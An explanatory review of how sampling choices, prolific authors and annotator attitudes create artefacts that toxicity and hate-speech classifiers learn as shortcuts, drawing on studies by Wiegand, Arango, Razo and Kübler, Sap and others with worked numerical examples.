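# Annotation artefacts and shortcut learning in toxicity classifiers

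## What toxicity classifiers are, and what counts as a shortcut

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic, hateful or abusive. Websites use these scores to decide which comments to remove or send to human moderators, and researchers use them to count abuse in collections too large for anyone to read. Nearly all of these models learn from examples. People label thousands of posts as toxic or acceptable, and training fits the model to whatever in the wording correlates with those labels.

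A word can be associated with the toxic label without making a post toxic. If most posts in a collection that mention Muslims are attacks on them, the word "Muslim" predicts the label, and a model can score well by reacting to that word. Researchers call such a pattern in the data an artefact, and the rule a model learns from it a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on new posts from the same collection but badly elsewhere, such as on a forum where Muslims discuss their week.

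### How a classifier is made

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe a four-step process: sample posts, have people label them, turn the text into numbers, and fit a model that predicts the labels. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) followed these steps in an early project, *Ex Machina*, to measure personal attacks across the 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another.

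They began with a random sample of 37,611 comments. Only 0.9% were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. These comments were written around the time of the block, and 16.9% of them were attacks. Almost every project in this field has the same shortage and deals with it in a similar way.

Wulczyn and colleagues paid workers on an online platform to label the comments. At least ten workers, who had all passed a short test, judged each comment, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.45. Researchers usually treat the majority's verdict as the correct label. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried training on the share of workers who thought the comment contained an attack, so that seven out of ten became 0.7. This gave better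 predictions, even of the majority's verdict.

The model counted short runs of letters, which survive the misspellings common in online swearing, and turned the counts into a probability. Training adjusts the weight on each run of letters to lower the average cross-entropy loss over all the comments. For one comment, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Many later classifiers replace the letter counts with a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, but the usual training still minimises an average loss.

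The last step is to test the model. The researchers split their labelled comments at random into three parts, one to train the model, one to choose between versions of it and one to test it. Testing on examples set aside from the same dataset is called a held-out test. On the part used to choose between versions, the best version ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment 96.6% of the time.

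Two of the three researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. Jigsaw also built Perspective API, a service that returns a toxicity score for any text sent to it. In many studies of shortcuts, researchers test Perspective's models or train their own on data that Jigsaw released.

### Toxicity, offensive language, abuse and hate speech

Toxicity is the broadest of the four terms. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. This definition depends on the effect on a reader, so a comment can be toxic without containing a swear word or targeting anyone. Offensive language is identified by its vocabulary and tone, and includes profanity, vulgarity and slurs. Hate speech is defined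 by its target. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members.

The term "abuse" has the least settled meaning. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, use it for the whole field, from hate speech and harassment to trolling and plain profanity. They separate attacks on a person, attacks on a group, and incivility, which may have no target, as when someone swears at a missed bus. An attack on a group may contain no rude words, for example if someone calmly writes that a religious minority should lose the vote.

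Datasets draw these lines differently partly because their makers have different goals. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets and found that some were built to remove illegal speech, others to keep discussions pleasant or to spare human moderators. The theory behind the labels also differs. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, took their eleven criteria partly from critical race theory. A tweet meets them if it uses a racist or sexist slur, but also if it criticises a minority without a well-founded argument or supports a hashtag such as "#BanIslam".

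Some label categories are broad because annotators could not reliably tell narrower ones apart. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) first gave workers written definitions of five kinds of bad conduct: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. When they sent 88 inappropriate tweets back to between ten and twenty workers each, agreement on the kind of conduct fell sharply. Workers used "offensive" and "abusive" for much the same tweets. The researchers merged those two with "aggressive", kept "hateful", and dropped "cyberbullying" because a single tweet cannot show repeated conduct. With the shorter list, at least four workers in five agreed on almost 70% of tweets.

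The same post can therefore get different labels under different definitions. A tweet that quotes a rap lyric containing "bitch" is sexist under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, because it contains a slur. Davidson and colleagues told their workers that no single word makes a tweet hate speech, and the workers tended to mark sexist language as merely offensive. Under the toxicity definition, the label depends on whether the tweet would make a reader leave the discussion. For this reason, Vidgen and Derczynski warn against simply pooling datasets, and add that even two datasets with the same stated task may apply it differently.

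### The main datasets

Five collections recur in the research. Many of the artefacts come from how their makers found the posts, which is shown in the third column.

| Dataset | Size | How the researchers found the posts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Searches for slurs, contested hashtags and topics such as Islam | 20% sexist, 12% racist, the rest neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | Words from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate terms | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive, most of the rest neither |
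| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | About 70,000 at random, 10,000 for a negative tone and an offensive word | Abusive 11%, hateful 7.5%, spam 22.5%, normal 59% (shares of all judgments) |
| Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues | 115,737 comments | A random sample plus comments by blocked users | 11.7% personal attacks |
| Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues | 1.8 million comments | The archive of a commenting service for news sites | 8% toxic |

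Jigsaw also released Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels for a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In many papers, "the Jigsaw data" refers to this version. Civil Comments was a plug-in that, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 until it shut down in 2017. The Civil Comments dataset is especially useful because workers also labelled 450,000 of the comments for the genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities they mentioned, so researchers can check a classifier group by group.

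### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic (80 of 120, or 67%). Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier flags (40 of 900, or 4.4%).

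All of these measures depend on a threshold, the score above which a comment is flagged, but average precision does not. It is calculated by ranking the comments from highest score to lowest, taking the precision at the position of each toxic comment, and averaging these values. If the only two toxic comments rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

The same classifier's precision changes with the share of toxic comments in the data. If the classifier in the table receives 10,000 comments of which only 100 are toxic, it still catches 80, but its false positive rate of 4.4% now produces about 440 false alarms, and precision drops from 67% to 15%. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that in a dataset that is 70% hate speech, flagging everything achieves 70% precision and perfect recall. A fall in precision on new data therefore does not prove that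 a classifier relies on a shortcut.

Averages over classes can also hide poor performance on a single class. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech, the project's main concern, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Offensive tweets made up three quarters of the data and kept the average high.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

The term "annotation artifacts" comes from a different task, natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise, might be true, or cannot be true. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for the task, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018)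 trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct answer depends on the premise, the classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with 34 to 35% for always guessing the most common label.

The workers often used "nobody" or "no" to contradict a premise, added a purpose such as "to catch a stick" to write something possible but not certain, and removed detail to write something certain, for example by changing "dogs" to "animals". Several of these habits match the one example in their instructions. Models that were given the premise also benefited from these patterns. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong, though some of that gap may come from the second group being harder. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts don't make any individual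 example incorrect. A sentence with "nobody" in it may be a good contradiction, but too many of the contradictions follow that pattern.

In most toxicity datasets, workers label existing posts rather than write new ones, so the patterns come from how people choose and label the posts. The definition of an artefact therefore has to widen to any pattern in a dataset that predicts the label because of how people collected or labelled the data, rather than because of what the label means.

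The last clause is necessary because a feature can predict a label without being a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) define artefacts purely statistically: an attribute *a* and a label *y* form an artefact whenever P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. By that test, "idiot" is an artefact in any dataset labelled for insults. But calling people idiots is a way of insulting them, so a model that learns this has learned part of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava concede the same point for film reviews, where words of praise predict a good rating because the rating measures praise. Whether swear words are a shortcut depends on the label, since they are what a profanity label measures but at best a hint of hate speech. Statistics alone can't settle this, so somebody has to specify what the label was meant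 to measure.

An artefact is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is something the model learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore give correct answers, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

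Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that new examples from the same source do not share. A held-out test exposes overfitting but cannot distinguish the three rules for stars and moons, because all three pass. Distinguishing them requires a distribution shift, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data. For toxicity classifiers, the common form is a cross-dataset test, which uses posts that other people collected or labelled by a different process.

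Not every artefact becomes a shortcut, so a list of suspicious words in a dataset shows only which shortcuts a model might have learned. In MultiNLI, pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis have about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava edited such pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and found no reliance on it in either BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

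### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 comments, 1,000 are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 100 comments, 60 of which are toxic. The odds of toxicity are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9, across the whole dataset, and 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, among comments with the word. The odds with the word are therefore 1.5 ÷ (1/9) = 13.5 times the overall odds. They are 14.3 times the odds for comments without the word, a figure called the odds ratio. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) also measures this association. If the word and the label were independent, about 10 toxic comments would contain "gay". Because 60 do, the PMI is the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.8.

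A model that gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic has an average loss of 0.325. A model that gives 60% to comments with "gay" and 9.5% to the rest has an average loss of 0.317. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 100 comments with the word, where the average loss falls from 1.42 to 0.67. Training that minimises average loss will therefore move towards the second model. The loss would be the same whether the word was inherently associated with toxicity or only appeared to be because somebody had collected the comments by searching for quarrels about gay marriage.

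A real classifier also uses the other words in a comment, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Take a model that adds up the evidence word by word. If the other words in "I am gay and I live in Leeds" give no evidence either way, the comment starts at odds of 1 to 9 of being toxic and ends with a 60% chance. If friendlier words lower the odds to 1 to 50, "gay" raises the chance to 21%. Davidson and colleagues report a case of this sort, in which their classifier wrongly marked as hateful or offensive a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor.

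A larger network could in principle learn to tell from context when the word matters. Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why it often does not: once a simple predictor works, further learning reduces the cross-entropy loss only a little, and the usual optimisation methods tend towards simple functions. Much of their evidence comes from images, so it gives reason to expect shortcuts in text classifiers but does not demonstrate them.

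The crudest version of the rule flags every comment that contains "gay". About 60% of its flags are correct on held-out comments, because a random split gives the test set the same mixture as the training data. On a forum where 2 in 100 mentions are toxic, only 2% of its flags are correct. The ranking of the two probability models also reverses. The model that learned the cue did better on the held-out test, but on the forum's comments with the word it has a loss of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the model that ignored the cue. Collecting ten times as many comments from the original source would not change the held-out ranking.

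The drop from 60% to 2% can occur even if the forum is as toxic overall as the dataset, with 10% of all comments toxic in both. In that case, the word lowers the odds of toxicity on the forum by a factor of about 5, whereas it raises them in the dataset. Changing the threshold cannot correct this reversal.

One way to see signs of the fault within the dataset is to split the held-out comments by whether they contain the word. The crude rule flags 40 of 9,000 acceptable comments, a false positive rate of 0.4%, which seems too low to cause concern. But those 40 are all of the acceptable comments that contain the word. This check only helps if someone already suspects the word.

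The identity labels in Civil Comments allow such a split on real data. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.0% of all the comments are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention homosexual people, so the odds of toxicity are about 4.6 times as high in the second group. The comparison is rough because models helped choose which comments workers checked for identities. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on a version of these data with ordinary training and measured its accuracy in 16 groups, each combining one of eight identities with one of the two toxicity labels. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy in the lowest-scoring group was 59.0%.

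## How the choice of posts creates misleading cues

Abuse is about as rare in random samples from Twitter as in those from Wikipedia. Founta and colleagues estimated that it makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets. At a rate of 1%, a team that wants 1,000 abusive tweets has to label about 100,000, and with five workers per tweet it pays for half a million judgments. Researchers therefore collect posts from places where they expect to find abuse, which is called focused sampling.

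*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Researchers most often collected posts by searching for keywords or hashtags, a method used for 73 datasets. For 26 datasets, they took posts from pages or forums that attract abuse, or posts sent to particular accounts. For 25, they took posts written by particular users. Many teams combined several methods.

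A keyword becomes associated with the abusive label when researchers use several search terms that attract different amounts of abuse. A single search term would not have this effect, because a word that appears in every post cannot help a classifier tell one post from another. Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts containing "immigrant", of which 600 are abusive, and 1,000 containing "halal", of which 100 are abusive. A classifier could then flag every post with "immigrant", without having learned anything about abuse, and catch 600 of the 700 abusive posts, with 60% of its flags correct.

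### Topic

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on each of six datasets after merging the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". Three datasets began as random samples and were supplemented with posts that were likely to be abusive: the Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle contest, Founta and colleagues' tweets, and a small mixed collection by Razavi and colleagues. Warner and Hirschberg, Waseem and Hovy, and Kumar and colleagues built the other three, and largely determined the topics themselves, for example by choosing search terms or Facebook pages.

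Wiegand and colleagues also estimated how much of the abuse in each dataset was explicit by counting the abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The rest is mostly implicit abuse, such as stereotypes and sarcasm, which should be harder to detect because no particular words identify it. Held-out scores were mostly lower for datasets with less explicit abuse. The Wikipedia comments, with 77% explicit abuse, had a macro F1 of 88.2, and Kumar and colleagues' Facebook posts, with 33%, had 70.4. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were the exception, with a macro F1 of 80.5 even though only 44% of the abuse was explicit.

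To find out why, the researchers ranked the words in two of the Twitter datasets by their PMI with the abusive label. These are the top ten:

| Dataset | Words, highest PMI first |
|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | bitch, the n-word (plural), motherfucker, fucking, the n-word (singular), idiot, asshole, fuck, fuckin, pussy |
| Waseem and Hovy | commentator, comedian, football, announcer, pedophile, mankind, sexist, sport, outlaw, driver |

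The words associated with abuse in Founta and colleagues' dataset are swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, most of the associated words are not abusive. That dataset contains many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and a large share of these are sexist, so words about sport became associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues tested whether a classifier had learned this cue. They trained it on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football and sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were wrong.

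They also removed words from the dataset and repeated the held-out test. Macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 without 25 topic words that they judged to have no connection with abuse, and to 76.3 without the 17 terms that Waseem and Hovy had searched for. Some search terms, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism", were associated with abusive tweets, and others, such as "gamergate", with acceptable ones. The word-removal test is weaker evidence than the football tweets, because removing any 25 highly predictive words would probably lower the score, and the researchers did not try removing 25 insults for comparison. The score of 74.7 is also not a measure of performance without shortcuts, because they took their topic words only from the 100 words with the highest PMI and expected to find more further down the list.

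Waseem and Hovy had seen part of the problem. One of their search terms was "MKR", for the Australian television programme *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They noted that many of the sexist tweets came from the programme's viewers and called this a "sampling effect". The letters "kat", from one contestant's name, were among the strongest signs of sexism in their classifier. They had hoped that searching for contentious terms would also bring in harmless uses of the same words. It did bring in some, such as a tweet arguing against a ban on Muslims, but harmless tweets about "Muslims" do not balance the tweets about football.

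The other two datasets with chosen topics have similar artefacts. In Warner and Hirschberg's data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. In Kumar and colleagues' data, ordinary Arabic first names predict abuse. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* (Wich, Eder and colleagues, 2021) also reports topical words at the top of the lists for several newer datasets. These include "liberals", "gun" and "antifa" in a dataset of offensive tweets from 2019, "china" and "virus" in one about prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, and sports terms in an Arabic one.

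If classifiers depend on the topics of one dataset, they should do worse on others. Wiegand and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. The table gives macro F1, with results on held-out data from the training dataset in bold.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
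| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, where the test posts are the same. On the Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets scores within four points of the one trained on Wikipedia, while the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets is 27 points behind. Dataset size does not explain this gap. Razavi and colleagues' dataset has 1,525 posts, less than a tenth as many as Waseem and Hovy's, but training on it gives better results on both the Wikipedia comments and Founta's tweets.

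Differences in definition might explain some of it. Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, so their "neither" class can include other kinds of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues merged the labels into two classes, which cannot correct this. The comparison is also less clear because a classifier trained on Kumar and colleagues' data scores almost as well on the Wikipedia comments (69.3) as on its own held-out posts (70.4). The table shows that Waseem and Hovy's held-out score was misleading, but the football tweets are more direct evidence of why.

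### Author

None of Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms concerns sport, so the football tweets may have come from the small number of prolific accounts they identified during their first searches. When a few people write most of the abusive posts in a dataset, a classifier can learn their favourite subjects and phrases instead of learning to recognise abuse, even if it never sees their usernames.

Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 1,915 racist tweets, 99% of the total, and that two others had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) reported that two users produced 65% of the hateful tweets in the same dataset. The figures differ mainly because the 70% is the share of sexist tweets written by the two most prolific sexist accounts, while the 65% is the share of all racist and sexist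 tweets written by one sexist account and one racist account. That sexist account wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and the racist account wrote 96% of the racist ones.

Deleted tweets probably account for the remaining gap. Waseem and Hovy published tweet identifiers rather than texts, so later teams could download only the tweets still online. By late 2018, Arango and colleagues could retrieve only 14,949 of the original 16,914. Each account's share depends on whose tweets have disappeared. The most prolific sexist account in Wiegand and colleagues' count had 1,320 sexist tweets, which is 39% of the 3,383 in the original dataset. Arango and colleagues found a share of 44% for the top account in their copy.

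With so few authors, recognising them is almost enough to solve the task. Arango and colleagues calculated that labelling all tweets by one user sexist, all tweets by another racist and everything else harmless would give a macro F1 of 87%. Wiegand and colleagues mention two earlier projects that reported better results after giving classifiers information about authors. The calculation also casts doubt on these projects, because both teams had tested their methods only on this dataset.

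Arango and colleagues had started by asking why two teams had published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on these tweets while social media companies still struggled to detect hate speech. They examined the teams' code and found that each team had let information from the test tweets into training.

Badjatiya and colleagues trained a neural network to represent words as numbers, then trained a second model to classify tweets using those numbers. They held out some tweets when training the second model, but they had already trained the network on every tweet and its label. When Arango and colleagues trained both models on only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

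In the other project, Agrawal and Awekar made three copies of every hateful tweet to balance the classes, and only then split the data into training and test sets. If 15% of the copies go into the test set, a hateful tweet there has a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having at least one of its other two copies in the training set. A program that only recognised repeats would therefore find nearly all the hateful tweets in the test set. When Arango and colleagues copied hateful tweets within the training set only, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

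These errors came from the testing, not from how Waseem and Hovy chose the tweets. The dataset's own artefacts remained, and Arango and colleagues looked for their effect in two ways. They first tested both models on tweets from a 2019 competition on detecting hate against women and immigrants. Macro F1 was 47.5 for Badjatiya and colleagues' model and 47.2 for Agrawal and Awekar's, and both missed about seven in eight hateful tweets. They then split the original dataset by author, so that nobody's tweets were in both the training and the test set. Macro F1 was 43.9 and 34.9 respectively, and the models caught only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

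Splitting the tweets by author also changed the type of hate in the test set and, in two of the three versions, the proportion of hateful tweets. In all three, the account behind nearly all the racist tweets was in the training set, so the hateful tweets in the test set were almost exclusively sexist. In two, hateful tweets made up around 60% of the test set, compared with 27% of the training set. Recall does not depend on that balance, so the low recall is the more reliable sign that the models failed, but it does not show whether they had memorised an author's style or an author's subjects. Arango and colleagues tried to fix the problem by capping the number of tweets per author and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Results on the competition tweets improved, but this changed the topics as well as the authors, so the reason for the improvement is also unclear.

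Extreme concentration of authors may be specific to this dataset. Wich and colleagues looked for it in three other English collections and three Arabic ones and did not find it. But for most of these collections they could check only the tweets that were still online, and between 37% and 58% of the tweets in the English ones were no longer available. Hateful tweets had disappeared more often than others, so the check may have missed some prolific abusers.

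### Platform and sentence structure

Acceptable posts can have artefacts too. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels into 20 topics, using a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. Eleven of the topics were about running Wikipedia, with words such as "page", "edit", "source" and "copyright". These topics covered 54% of all comments and 58% of the acceptable ones, but only 18% of the toxic ones.

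These shares imply that about 3% of the comments on Wikipedia's own business are toxic, compared with 17% of the rest. A comment that doesn't mention editing is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that does. This cue is of little use on Twitter, where few people discuss editing. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on comments from the eleven topics, it caught more abusive tweets than models trained on other topics, but it also wrongly flagged many more ordinary tweets, apparently because they did not resemble comments on Wikipedia's business.

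The effect is much smaller when the classifier learns from the whole dataset. The table shows the percentage of tweets it classified correctly before and after the researchers removed the acceptable comments on Wikipedia business from the training data.

| Tweets in the test | All comments | Without acceptable comments on Wikipedia business |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% |
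| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% | 30% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35% | 40% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% |

Removing acceptable comments also raises the proportion of toxic ones, which by itself makes a classifier flag more comments of every kind. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested for this effect by removing acceptable comments at random. The classifier then caught more abuse but made more mistakes on normal tweets, whereas removing the Wikipedia topics improved both results. Macro F1 on held-out Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89, so an ordinary test would not have shown that more than half of the acceptable comments were not helping the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. The researchers attribute most of these misses to the difference between general toxicity and sexism, and to the scarcity of sexist examples in the Wikipedia data.

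A search can also restrict sentence structure. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) built a dataset of implicit abuse by searching Twitter for sentences in which an identity group (women, Jews, Muslims or gay people) is the subject of a negative verb, such as "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms". Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, trained three kinds of classifier on this dataset. Macro F1 was between 71 and 74 on held-out sentences but between 51 and 59 on implicitly abusive tweets that other researchers had found without searching for this pattern, a drop of 15 to 21 points.

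Parent and colleagues considered two other explanations for the drop. First, the acceptable examples in the new test might have been unusually hard, since nearly all of them were abuse aimed at something other than an identity group. But when these were replaced with harmless tweets, two of the three classifiers did worse and the third did only slightly better. Second, the new tweets attacked a wider range of groups. Keeping only the hateful tweets about the original groups raised scores by between 1 and 7 points, so the wider range explained part of the drop. After some of the new tweets were added to the training data, scores rose to between 65 and 71.

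Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern created a syntactic bias. This is plausible, but their last experiment added new training examples, which would also have helped if the problem had been vocabulary, subject matter or the habits of a different set of annotators. The problem also differs from the football cue because every sentence in the 2022 dataset matches the search pattern, whether it is hateful or not, so the pattern cannot predict the label. The classifiers lack training examples of abuse in other forms, which is a gap in coverage rather than an artefact.

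English hate speech datasets also have a geographic gap. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) located the users who posted about 50,000 tweets in these datasets and found that most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, a far higher proportion than those countries' share of English speakers. They attribute this to both Twitter's user base and how researchers sampled from it. They did not test classifiers, but they illustrate the potential problem with "Paki", which is a racial slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan.

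### Separating the sampling method from the source

Wiegand and colleagues' six datasets differ not only in their sampling but also in their source websites, annotators and labelling rules. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to remove these other differences by applying both sampling methods to the same collection of labelled posts. They did this separately for the Wikipedia comments from Kaggle and for Civil Comments.

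From each collection, they drew sets of 20,000 posts, either at random or from posts containing words on contentious topics such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also drew sets of posts that mentioned Trump. They then trained and tested a classifier within each set. The table gives averages over three sets of each kind.

| Collection | How they chose the posts | Share abusive | F1 on abusive posts |
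|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | At random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | At random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method. The table supports this, since the two collections differ by 32 points with random sampling and by 23 with topic words. But they understate the effect of sampling by putting it at "about 1%". On the abusive class, using topic words lowered scores by 13.6 points in the Wikipedia comments and 4.8 in Civil Comments. The lower share of abuse in the Wikipedia topic samples may explain part of the drop there, but it cannot explain the drop in Civil Comments, where the share rose. The breadth of the topic also matters, since abuse was easier to detect among posts about Trump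 than in either of the other Civil Comments samples.

Razo and Kübler also question the link between focused sampling and implicit abuse. The lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues used to identify explicit abuse matched 77% of the acceptable posts in a random sample of Wikipedia comments, so it evidently contains many harmless words. Using a list of 151 words checked by three native speakers, Razo and Kübler found explicit terms in 64% of the abusive Wikipedia comments chosen at random and 65% of those chosen by topic. In Civil Comments, choosing by topic raised the figure from 32% to 39%. The high share of implicit abuse in the datasets of Waseem and Hovy and of Kumar and colleagues may therefore come from the datasets' sources or definitions.

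Comparing samples from one collection keeps the website and the labelling process constant, which Wiegand and colleagues could not do. However, the comparison cannot show which aspect of the source matters, because Wikipedia and Civil Comments differ in both text and labelling. Its focused sampling is also milder than Waseem and Hovy's, because it uses a broad list of topic words and does not deliberately search for prolific abusers.

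A more basic limitation is that Razo and Kübler trained and tested on the same kind of sample, where a shortcut raises the score. Measuring the damage from focused sampling would require training on a topic-based sample and testing on a random one from the same collection. Razo and Kübler proposed training and testing on differently chosen samples as future work. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues later studied transfer between datasets in *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (2023) and found that combinations that better covered topics from outside the training data made detection more reliable.

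## How annotators and instructions shape the labels

Focused sampling can link a word to the abusive label even if every label is correct, and annotators' mistakes can do the same in a random sample. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 30% of harmless posts with a mild swear word as toxic, but only 3% of harmless posts without it. The word then predicts the label better than it predicts actual toxicity. A classifier that relies on the word will still do well on a held-out test, because the same people labelled the test posts and made the same kind of mistakes.

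Annotators' mistakes contribute most to shortcut learning when many annotators make the same mistake about the same sort of post. Mistakes unrelated to the wording make the labels noisier, but they don't turn any particular word into a cue.

### Who does the labelling

In 2016, Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and anti-racism activists with labels from paid crowd workers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) report in *Dealing with Disagreements* that the two groups disagreed systematically. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that the feminists' labels also differed from those of the anti-racism activists. The comparison shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but it can't show why, because activists and crowd workers probably differ in knowledge, politics and experience.

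For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swear words but no slurs, and five were ordinary posts in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak.

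The table gives correlations between attitudes and ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the researchers reported no clear link.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Posts with swear words, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
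| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts (0.57² = 0.33), but for less than 1% of the variation on AAE posts. Part of the first result is almost guaranteed, because people are unlikely to call a post racist if they agree with it. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism.

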